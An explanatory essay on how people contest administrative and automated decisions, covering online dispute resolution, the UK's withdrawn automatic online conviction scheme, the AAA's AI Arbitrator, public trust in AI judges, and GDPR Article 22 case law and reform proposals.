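Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2016) found this kind of sorting in a field experiment in Indonesia. They compared villages where people had to apply for a cash benefit with villages where the government enrolled people automatically using the same asset test. Recipients were substantially poorer where they had to apply, mainly because better-off people expected to fail the test and didn't bother. Making the application more onerous did not improve the sorting further. Sorting also occurred in Pennsylvania, where the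 people who enrolled because of the letters and help were less needy on average than those who enrolled without them.

The effort of appealing also deters people for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Someone certain to win $80 will not spend $100 worth of time on an appeal, while someone with a 5% chance of winning $10,000 will. A person who reads slowly, works shifts or is seriously ill has a higher c, and so needs a better case to justify appealing than a healthy person with a flexible job. The office closures suggest how much harm this can do, because most of the people who gave up may have been entitled to benefits.

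Medicare Advantage data provide a rough test of whether the effort of appealing keeps out weak cases. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the share of appealed denials that were overturned stayed above 80% every year. That second share should have fallen if the additional appeals were weaker. Insurers may have made worse decisions over the same period, which would have hidden a fall, but the simplest explanation is that many good cases remained among the denials nobody appealed.

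## Opting in: online dispute resolution, online conviction and AI arbitrators

Moving a dispute online can remove much of the effort that stops people from contesting a decision. Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through a website or app, by negotiation, mediation or decision. Some ODR systems use software to settle the case, while others use it only to get people to a human decision-maker sooner.

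### Four stages of an online dispute

Most ODR systems have up to four stages, each more expensive to run than the last. In diagnosis, software asks about the problem and explains what the law or the company's rules allow. Some people then solve the problem themselves or find that they have no case. In negotiation, the two sides exchange offers through the website, often by choosing from standard solutions such as a refund or a replacement. In mediation, a neutral person helps them agree but cannot impose an outcome. In the last stage, a person or a program decides the case.

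If half of the remaining disputes ended at each of the first three stages, only one in eight would need a decision. A small staff could then handle a large caseload. But a dispute can end early because the parties settled fairly or because one of them gave up, and the number of closed cases doesn't show which.

### Claims on eBay and PayPal

In 1999 the online marketplace eBay asked Ethan Katsh's team at the University of Massachusetts to try mediating disputes between buyers and sellers by email. The team handled about 200 in two weeks. Human mediators could not keep up with eBay's growth, so the company turned to software. By about 2010, eBay and PayPal, the payment company it then owned, were handling some 60 million disputes a year. According to Colin Rule, who ran the system, software settled about 90% of them without staff.

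In PayPal's dispute process, either side can lose by missing a deadline. A buyer has 180 days after paying to open a dispute with the seller. If the two don't agree, the buyer has 20 days from opening the dispute to turn it into a claim, which PayPal decides. If the buyer misses that deadline, PayPal closes the dispute permanently. A seller who doesn't respond to a claim, usually within ten days, normally has to refund the buyer. A buyer who loses can still go to court.

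In 2012, Rule compared how active eBay buyers were before and after they filed a dispute. Buyers became more active afterwards, even if they lost. Only those whose cases took more than six weeks became less active. This suggests that buyers care a lot about speed when little money is at stake, but continued shopping doesn't show that the decisions were right.

### Tribunals and courts online

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 for disputes between owners of flats in shared buildings. Since 2017 it has also decided most small claims of up to C$5,000 in the province. For the diagnosis stage, people use its free Solution Explorer, where they answer questions, read explanations of the law and get template letters. Anyone who still wants to claim applies online. The two sides can negotiate, then a case manager tries to help them settle, and finally a tribunal member decides,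 usually on written evidence. Most people represent themselves.

The tribunal therefore uses software mainly to help people reach a human. But people have lost some choice after the decision. Until mid-2022, someone who disagreed with a small claims decision could file an objection and take the case to the Provincial Court. Now they can only ask a higher court to review whether the decision was lawful, which is harder to do without a lawyer.

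England's Online Civil Money Claims service opened to the public in 2018 for claims of up to £10,000. Defendants have 14 days to reply, or 28 if they acknowledge the claim, and either side can propose a settlement online. Since May 2024, the parties to most small claims must attend a free telephone mediation session of up to an hour. A judge decides the cases that remain.

Putting the form online has not solved the problem of defendants who don't reply. About nine in ten county court judgments in England and Wales are default judgments. That figure covers the whole county court, including bulk claims by utility companies and debt buyers, so it doesn't measure how well the online service works. The service also cannot increase the number of judges, and small claims that went to trial in 2024 took about 50 weeks on average to reach trial.

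### Pilots in American courts

J.J. Prescott (2017) studied Michigan courts that let people deal with traffic tickets and similar cases on a website. Users explained their situation, and a judge or prosecutor replied without a hearing. After the courts adopted the platform, cases finished much faster and defaults fell sharply. People who chose the website may already have been more willing to respond, which could explain part of the improvement.

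In September 2018 Utah began piloting an online platform for small claims in West Valley City. Claimants had seven days after filing to register, and defendants had 14 days after receiving the papers. A trained facilitator then helped them negotiate by message, and cases that didn't settle went to trial. Defendants who neither registered nor got an exemption risked a default judgment. Researchers at the University of Arizona (2020) watched people try the platform and found that some struggled to get from the paper summons to the website, to register and to understand the legal terms.

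Michigan's website gave people another way to respond, while Utah's added a step that defendants could miss. This difference may affect default rates more than the quality of the software does.

### Why the EU closed its platform

The European Union opened an ODR platform in 2016 for complaints about online purchases. The platform passed each complaint to the trader, and the two sides had 30 days to agree on an independent body to settle it. Traders had to link to the platform from their websites, but most had no duty to take part.

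In the first year, consumers submitted more than 24,000 complaints. About 85% closed automatically because the two sides had not agreed on a dispute body in time, and only about 2% reached one. The platform helped some other consumers, since traders sometimes settled privately after receiving a complaint. In 2023 the European Commission found that dispute bodies were handling only about 200 cases a year through the platform across the EU, and proposed closing it. It stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and shut down on 20 July.

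The table shows why a trader could ignore a complaint on the EU platform more safely than a seller could ignore one on PayPal.

| System | Who has to agree to use it | What happens if the other side does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal claims | The buyer, since sellers accept the rules when they join | The buyer normally gets a refund |
| British Columbia's tribunal | Nobody, since the law sends most small claims there | The tribunal can decide without them |
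| English online money claims | The claimant, by choosing to file online | The claimant can ask for a default judgment |
| EU platform, 2016–2025 | The consumer and the trader | The complaint closed after 30 days |

If both sides must opt in to a system, the side that benefits from delay, usually the one that owes money, can block the process by refusing. Removing this veto makes the system more useful to claimants, but it also means the other side can lose by default.

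### How automatic online conviction would work

Under the British government's plan for automatic online conviction, a conviction would need only the defendant's agreement. Ministers first tried to legislate for it in 2017, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for an election, according to The Register's *Ministry of Justice scraps 'conviction by computer' law* (2017). Parliament passed the scheme in 2022, adding seven sections to the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*.

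The scheme covers only offences that carry no prison sentence and that the government has named in regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament. The defendant must be an adult or an organisation, and the prosecutor must have served the charge and a notice under the single justice procedure. The defendant then receives an electronic offer. Accepting it includes pleading guilty and results directly in conviction.

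A notice then lists what the defendant owes and gives 28 days to pay. The bill includes a preset fine, a surcharge to fund services for victims, prosecution costs and sometimes compensation. The prosecutor sets the costs and, up to a limit, the compensation.

The table shows the amounts in the government's draft regulations, *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)*, with the totals added.

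| Offence | Fine | Surcharge (40%) | Maximum compensation | Total before prosecution costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid train ticket | £66 | £26.40 | £10 | £102.40 |
| No valid ticket on certain trams and the Tyne and Wear network | £80 | £32 | £10 | £122 |
| Fishing with a rod without a licence | £123 | £49.20 | £10 | £182.20 |

A preset fine is the same for everyone, but courts normally take income into account. If a magistrate started from half a week's income, as for lower-level speeding, and took off a third for an early guilty plea, a £66 fine would match what someone on £198 a week would pay in court. Someone assessed at £120 a week would pay £40 in court, and someone on £440 about £147. On these assumptions, better-off defendants would pay less online than in court, and the poorest would pay more.

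A magistrates' court can later set the conviction aside if it appears unjust, or replace a penalty whose amount is unjust. The defendant or the prosecutor can apply, and the court can also act on its own initiative. One magistrate can grant an application to set aside a conviction, but only a larger court can refuse it, after giving both sides the chance to attend and argue. This is a better safeguard than many automated systems offer, provided the convicted person knows about it.

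### The argument over online conviction

The UK government proposed automatic online convictions mainly to save magistrates' time. About half of the cases in magistrates' courts were minor, carried no prison sentence and had no identifiable victim, according to its paper *Automatic online convictions and standard statutory penalty*. Many defendants already pleaded guilty in writing. Under the proposal, defendants with mitigating circumstances could still go before a magistrate.

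Lawyers said that a standard fare penalty would not distinguish people who could not afford a ticket from people who chose not to buy one. Ministers replied that the selected offences did not depend on dishonesty. They also denied that a computer would sentence anyone, saying that Parliament would approve the amounts in advance, according to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*. The government promised to provide evidence in plain English and help by telephone, and to advise people to consult a lawyer or Citizens Advice, a charity, before accepting.

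The Ministry of Justice expected to lose £168,000 in income at first and to save money only as it added more offences to the scheme. It planned a review within two years with a view to expanding the scheme.

This possible expansion worried JUSTICE, a law reform and human rights organisation. In *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022), a briefing for the House of Lords, JUSTICE noted that the bill would let the government add offences that go on police records, including some connected with protests and the sale of alcohol. It proposed an amendment to exclude these offences. It also wanted defendants to receive a document explaining the consequences of a conviction and where to find legal advice.

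JUSTICE argued that an easy process would encourage people to plead guilty without understanding what a criminal record could do to their work or travel. As an example of what could go wrong with the technology, it cited a fault in the courts' computer systems that had recorded more than 5,000 guilty pleas by mistake. Its point that most people do not respond to single justice notices is a weaker argument, because a scheme that applies only to people who accept an offer would neither cause that problem nor make it worse.

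The campaign group Fair Trials focused on the pressure to accept conviction. Its *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2021) argued that an instant result would appeal most to people who cannot take time off work or pay a lawyer, even if they are innocent. The European Court of Human Rights requires a defendant who gives up a trial in a plea bargain to understand the facts and the legal consequences and to act voluntarily. Fair Trials objected that nobody would check whether these conditions were met before the conviction.

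That objection is hard to answer with better wording on a screen. A judge who takes a guilty plea in person can notice when someone says "I'm guilty, but I did have a ticket", whereas a form can only catch the misunderstandings its designers expected. The cooling-off period helps people who have second thoughts, but it won't help someone who first learns the consequences years later, when applying for a job.

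### Whether the procedure is in use

The procedure does not appear to be in use. The sections of the Act that create it came into force in November 2023, and the government laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 4 December. It withdrew them from both Houses on 23 January 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), so they never became law. No reason for the withdrawal appears in the parliamentary record.

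Without such regulations, prosecutors cannot offer an automatic conviction for any offence. The version of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* in force in May 2026 still contained this requirement. The chapter on the single justice procedure in the UK government's March 2025 consultation on private prosecutors doesn't mention the option. But the power remains in the Act, so ministers could revive the scheme with new regulations, without a new Act.

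### How the AI Arbitrator drafts an award

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept the decision of someone they or an institution choose. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, launched the AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided entirely on documents. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

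Each side first submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes. The AI then produces a broader account of the case, including a timeline and the main issues, which the parties can comment on. The human arbitrator edits the list of issues, the AI analyses each one, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

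According to the American Arbitration Association, the parties see the summaries but not the AI's analysis or its draft award. They can therefore correct a misread invoice before the decision, but not a mistake in the legal reasoning. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft award either, but here the arbitrator starts from reasoning that software has written, so protection against such mistakes depends on how carefully the arbitrator checks it.

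### Changes in 2026

The American Arbitration Association expanded the system during 2026. In January, it began letting respondents file a reply in support of their counterclaims, according to an association update. The system still covered only construction disputes in February, according to the association's presentation *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), but it later opened to commercial cases.

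The association was already advertising savings in cost and time when Quinn Emanuel reported the lack of awards, so those figures could not have come from finished disputes between real parties.

The absence of awards is less surprising given that both sides must expect to benefit before they opt in. Suppose two companies are arguing over $50,000, and ordinary arbitration would cost each of them $10,000. A 40% saving, the middle of the advertised range, is worth $4,000 to each, or 8% of the amount in dispute. A company that thinks the AI route would lower its chance of winning by more than eight percentage points should refuse. The company that owes the money may also prefer a slower process. The American Arbitration Association says it received 580,000 new cases of all kinds in 2025, so there were plenty of disputes but too few in which both parties were willing to opt in.

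A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, gives one party a non-binding prediction of the outcome based on its own submission. The law firm Dechert reported that the tool was due in June. Parties often know little about their chance of winning, so an estimate could help them decide whether to pursue a case. But the prediction leaves out the other side's evidence, so it may be too optimistic if that evidence is good.

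### Three kinds of choice

Two businesses that choose the AI Arbitrator after a dispute has arisen are making about as free a choice as anyone can in a legal dispute. They know what the dispute is about, can ask their lawyers, and return to ordinary arbitration if either refuses. Quinn Emanuel explains that businesses can also agree in advance. That choice may be less free, because a small subcontractor who signs a large builder's standard contract may have no realistic chance of removing a clause that requires AI-assisted arbitration.

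Consumers in the United States often face this problem. Contracts for phones, credit cards and other services commonly require customers to arbitrate disputes and forbid them from joining class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced such a clause by five votes to four. Vincent and Liza Concepcion had complained of a $30.22 charge for sales tax on phones advertised as free. If an individual claim took $20 worth of their time, it would be worth bringing only if they had a better than 66% chance of winning, whereas a class action would have cost them almost nothing.

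AT&T's clause tried to address this by promising at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer. That makes arbitration attractive to customers who know about the promise and have the patience to claim it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, found in 2015 that few consumers took small claims to arbitration. Across six markets for financial products, the American Arbitration Association received about 600 individual cases a year, of which only about 25 came from consumers claiming $1,000 or less. Among surveyed credit card customers whose contracts had arbitration clauses, fewer than 7% understood that they could not sue in court. In 2017 the regulator banned clauses that blocked class actions, but Congress overturned the ban before companies had to comply.

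European law gives consumers more protection. Under EU rules, an agreement to use an out-of-court process does not bind a consumer if it was made before the dispute arose and takes away the right to go to court. British law treats a consumer arbitration clause as unfair for claims of up to £5,000.

Cheap AI arbitration could make a $30 claim worth bringing for a consumer. But if a clause makes it compulsory, the company chooses the system and its provider, and customers accept that choice before they have a dispute. So far the AI Arbitrator is available for commercial and construction cases, which the association treats separately from consumer cases. Consumers would have more freedom if companies had to accept AI arbitration whenever a customer asked for it, but customers could still choose to go to court.

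A defendant offered an automatic conviction has more formal protection than a consumer, since the offer comes after the accusation and the defendant can refuse it. But the accuser decides whether to make the offer, and a defendant who refuses still faces the charge, with the risk of a larger bill and perhaps a court hearing. EU data protection law doesn't count consent as free if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and a defendant's agreement may often not meet that standard.

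### Would people accept a machine judge?

In 2022 Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia published *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, which reports two experiments on imaginary cases. Participants rated proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. In some comparisons, an AI judge with these features seemed as fair as a human judge without them.

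The participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected more accurate decisions and more thorough consideration, rather than because they doubted that a machine would let them speak or understand their point of view, so evidence that automated decisions are accurate could change people's minds. Eric Posner's finding that AI models applied legal rules more consistently than judges is one example, though participants may still care about the sympathy the models lacked.

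People also care about what the machine does. Ayşe Yalçın and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,822 people and found that trust in AI judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases. Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel (2024) found in a survey that people thought it fairer for courts to use algorithms to gather information than to analyse it or choose the outcome. In a study of policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach (2023) found that people rated decisions fairest when a machine made predictions and a human stayed closely involved, and least fair when the decisions were fully automated. The AI Arbitrator has a human arbitrator at each stage, which should make it more acceptable, but it also uses AI for the analysis that many people would rather leave to a human.

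Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh (2025) found a similar result in criminal cases. They asked American adults about judges making bail and sentencing decisions, and participants saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than those who relied on AI.

Participants in Yalçın's experiments expected an AI judge to be faster and cheaper, but they still trusted human judges more and were more willing to bring a case before one. However, they were not spending their own money or waiting a year for a hearing. Rule's eBay data, which come from real disputes, suggest that delay can bother people more than losing. A fast machine decision may therefore be easier to accept for a missing parcel than for a criminal charge.

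Online conviction would have tested opt-in automated resolution with real money and a criminal record at stake. The Ministry of Justice planned to publish how many defendants received the offer, how many accepted it and how many changed their minds during the cooling-off period, but it withdrew the regulations before it could collect any of these figures.

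## GDPR Article 22: when a person can refuse a fully automated decision

The AI Arbitrator and online conviction both depend on people choosing the automated track. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions that a company or public body has left entirely to software. A 1995 EU directive contained a similar right, which went back to a French law of 1978.

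### Which decisions count

Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on someone, or affects them in a similarly significant way. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that give cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of similarly significant effects.

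Many small disputes probably fall below this standard. If PayPal's software rejects a buyer's claim for a €15 parcel, the effect may be too slight for Article 22 to give the buyer a right to a human decision. But companies have the strongest reason to automate small claims, because a person's time can cost more than the sum in dispute.

Article 22 doesn't cover police and prosecutors when they deal with crime. They come under a separate 2016 directive, which allows harmful decisions by software alone only if a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

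### Contract, law and consent

Article 22 has three exceptions. Under the contract exception, an organisation can automate a decision that is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists, but an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist.

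The legal exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, for example to detect tax evasion. The consent exception requires explicit consent, such as a signed statement or a clear "yes" to a specific question. All three exceptions are narrower for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let people obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. People who agree to an automated decision therefore keep the right to contest it, unlike defendants who plead guilty and give up their trial. When the organisation relies on a law that authorises the automation, these rights aren't guaranteed, because the law must include "suitable measures" to protect people but legislators decide what those measures are.

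Even where the right to contest applies, the reviewer usually works for the organisation that made the decision. The GDPR normally allows a month for a response, and up to two more for complex requests. It doesn't suspend the decision in the meantime. If a letting agent's software rejects a tenant, the tenant could win the review after someone else has moved into the flat.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

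SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people and calculates scores that predict whether they will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but said the weight it gave each piece of data was a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court.

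SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. If the courts had accepted this, borrowers could have been left without an explanation of their scores, because lenders couldn't explain them and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as the decision-maker.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

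Credit agencies whose scores carry this much weight now need one of the three exceptions. The contract exception is an awkward fit because the applicant wants a contract with the lender, not the agency. The Court also had serious doubts about the German law on scoring, but left it to the German court to decide whether that law was a valid basis.

The Court also settled a disagreement among lawyers over whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. It called the article a prohibition in principle that individuals don't need to invoke. A regulator can therefore act against an unlawful system without waiting for a complaint, which matters when few people complain.

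SCHUFA responded that its customers generally consider the score important but not usually the only deciding factor. The ruling does not cover a score that carries little weight, and a borrower cannot easily find out how a particular bank uses the score.

### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving the customer more details, citing trade secrecy.

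On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that the software would have approved them if they had lived at their current address for another year.

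A company can't withhold information about an automated decision simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest, reasoning that people cannot properly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The American benefit claimants Citron described had the same difficulty. The SCHUFA ruling had brought more decisions under Article 22, and this ruling made those decisions easier to contest.

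### When a person signs off the software's decision

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by giving a human a real part in the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

Several drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands for closing their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed each case, and a court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed in most of the cases, finding that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied.

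Many arrangements fall between a symbolic act and a proper review, and a human who corrects very little can leave people with weaker rights than they would have against software alone. Suppose a bank employee spends a minute on each loan the software recommends refusing, and overturns one refusal in 200. The software effectively decides 99.5% of these cases, but the bank can cite the overturned refusals as evidence that the employee has real influence. If a court agrees, rejected applicants lose the right to contest under Article 22 and the explanation that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would guarantee them.

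The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic, because an outside agency's score can count as the decision even if an employee at the bank signs the refusal. The Court did not decide what happens when a bank scores its own applicants.

### How often people use the right

SCHUFA was the Court of Justice's first ruling on Article 22, and it came five and a half years after the GDPR took effect. In 2022 Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed just over 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on the use of the article in the EU and the UK, where software assesses millions of people a year. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave had already described the 1995 version of the right as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around.

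These sources count disputes that reached a court or a regulator. People may also ask companies directly for a human review, but the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many do or how many succeed. Nobody can therefore calculate contest and overturn rates for Article 22 like those the Traffic Penalty Tribunal can calculate for parking and bus lanes.

Lack of awareness probably explains part of the silence. In a 2019 EU survey, 41% of people had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, fewer than had heard of the right to see their own data. Organisations may also have kept a human in the process to stay outside Article 22, which would have left fewer decisions to contest under it. That would be a success for the article if the humans made real decisions.

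### When consent is free

Under the consent exception, a company can make fully automated decisions about people who explicitly agree to them. It could encourage people to agree by charging less for the automated process, much as some institutions give discounts for guilty pleas and uncontested parking fines. Whether this is lawful depends on whether consent is still freely given when refusing costs more.

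The GDPR's recitals require that people have a genuine choice and be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. Article 7 requires courts and regulators to take utmost account of whether a company has made a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. The company must also be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

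Public bodies are less able to rely on consent because, under the GDPR's recitals, consent is unlikely to be freely given when there is a clear imbalance of power. If a benefits agency offered faster payment to claimants who agreed to a fully automated decision, it would struggle to show that people in urgent need of money had a real choice.

The data protection authorities' guidelines on consent don't ban all incentives, but the company must show that people who received one still had a free choice. Neither the guidelines nor Article 7 specifies how large an incentive can be.

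### "Consent or pay" at Meta

The best-known dispute over whether a company can charge people who refuse concerns advertising. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Facebook users who refuse data processing that the service doesn't need must not have to give up the service entirely. Meta, which owns Facebook, could offer them an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

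That November, Meta gave European users a choice between accepting personalised ads and paying at least €9.99 a month for a version without ads. The campaign group noyb, which complained to regulators, cited a company that sells similar systems to websites. When visitors had to pay €1.99 a month to refuse tracking, 99.9% accepted it, although surveys suggested that only 3% to 10% of people wanted personalised ads. These figures come from different groups of people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a small fee can change most people's answers.

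In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in an opinion that large online platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between personalised advertising and a fee. It urged them to consider also offering a free option with advertising that uses less personal data. Meta challenged the opinion, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in April 2025 because the opinion was not binding.

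The European Commission reached a similar conclusion under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms that uses the GDPR's definition of consent. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for the version it had offered between March and November 2024. By then Meta had cut the fee by about 40% and added a free option with less personalised ads. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would change its offer again from January 2026 to let users choose between sharing all their data and sharing less.

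The dispute supports arguments both for and against a cheaper automated track. A company could rely on the Court's words about an appropriate fee, especially since a human decision costs more than an automated one. Customers could reply that the EDPB and the Commission both found a paid alternative inadequate. But both were considering platforms that people find hard to leave, and Meta earned its money from the processing users paid to avoid. A small insurer that has many competitors and passes on what it saves in staff time would have a better case.

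### Charging for a human and discounting the machine

Article 12(5) of the GDPR requires organisations to act on requests under Article 22 free of charge. A bank whose software rejects a loan under the contract or consent exception therefore cannot charge the applicant €30 for a human to review the decision, unless the bank can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

A discount for accepting an automated decision can have the same effect on the customer's budget as a fee for human assessment. Suppose an insurer charges €300 if a person assesses the application and €270 if software does. The insurer can call the €30 difference a discount for accepting software or a fee for a human, much as a gap in criminal sentences can be called a plea discount or a trial penalty. The GDPR clearly forbids charging €30 for a review after an automated decision, but it has no equally clear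 rule about a price difference beforehand.

| What the company does | Treatment under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Charges €30 for a human to review an automated decision | Unlawful under Article 12(5), apart from unfounded or excessive requests |
| Charges €30 less if the customer consents to an automated decision | Depends on whether the consent is free |
| Withdraws the €30 discount if the customer asks for a review | Very close to a fee for the review, but Article 12(5) doesn't mention discounts |
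| Charges €30 less and relies on the contract exception | No consent needed, but automation must be necessary for the contract |

Withdrawing the discount would put the most pressure on customers who want to contest a decision. Suppose the software uses the wrong date of birth and quotes €270 when the correct price is €230. If a customer asks for a review and loses, the price rises to €300. The customer stands to gain €40 or lose €30, so contesting makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 43%, even if it takes no time. If the discount stayed in place, any chance of winning would be enough. The lost discount is a price for exercising the right to contest, so Article 12(5) would have little value if companies could avoid it this way.

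A discount for accepting an automated first decision is easier to defend if it is close to what the company saves and the customer can still get a free review. The customer then gives up only the chance to have a human decide first. But someone who can barely afford the insurance may have no real choice about the €30. Equal prices alone don't ensure that consent is freely given either, because the human track may be much slower. A mortgage applicant who must wait six weeks for a person but gets an answer from software within minutes may lose the house by refusing the automated decision.

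EU lawmakers are also reconsidering when organisations can charge for requests. Current GDPR rules let them charge a reasonable fee or refuse if a request is excessive. Under the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a request would also count as excessive if the organisation could demonstrate an abusive intention. Repeated requests might be a sign of abusive intention but would not automatically count as excessive. The draft's examples of abuse include people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Regulators would need to distinguish these people from customers who contest a decision in good faith and then offer to settle.

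### The Commission's proposal to widen the contract exception

The June draft is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's version would have changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a provision setting out when they are allowed.

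That change is smaller than it sounds, because a rule that allows automated decisions only in three situations still forbids them in all others, and the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition. But removing the word "right" could make the article look less like something an individual can insist on.

The other change affects which decisions companies can automate. The Commission wanted the contract exception to apply even when a human could make the decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's explanation, gives legal certainty as the reason. The current wording is a real problem for companies because a lender, for example, can nearly always hire someone to read applications. On the strictest reading, an automated decision would almost never be necessary, so the contract exception would rarely apply.

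The drawback is that "necessary" would exclude very little. Under the Commission's explanation, companies should choose the less intrusive option when several automated systems would work equally well, but the comparison leaves out the option of a human decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explained in *The Digital Omnibus* that it opposed the change because it regards Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

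A wider contract exception would also make it less important whether consent is freely given. An insurer that can rely on the contract doesn't need the customer's consent, so it doesn't have to show that the customer had a real choice despite a discount or a long wait for a human. The customer would still have the right to contest the decision afterwards, but would have to know about that right and use it.

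The data protection authorities took a stricter view of necessity in their 2018 guidelines. On 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus.

### How the Council changed the text

The Council, which represents member state governments, first dropped the change. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The change returned in a different form a month later.

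The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, describes the new compromise. Article 22 would remain a right and a prohibition, and its three exceptions would keep their wording. But recital 38 would explain that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without software. The Council's Presidency, the member state that chairs the negotiations, considered the authorities' joint opinion while preparing the text.

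According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the next revision, in May, added a statement to the recital that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. The June draft kept both the right and the clarification about contracts.

Supporters of reform were disappointed that so much had moved into recitals. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that recitals can influence interpretation but are not binding as articles are. Recitals can still have a large effect. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice used one to support its broad reading of the word "decision". A lender accused of automating unnecessarily would have good reason to rely on recital 38, although a court could still find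 automation unnecessary for a particular contract.

The negotiations then slowed. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time in late June, and the Council took the proposal off its agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech technology industry association AAVIT. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on the Council's position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany reportedly objected over cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

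The agreed text runs to 179 pages, and public attention went mainly to cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. White's summary for privacy professionals, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, doesn't mention Article 22. The June draft is therefore the clearest guide to what the governments want, but the October wording may differ.

### What Parliament has to decide

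The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. On 25 June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members of Parliament are divided and have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, by Rijo's count. noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy.

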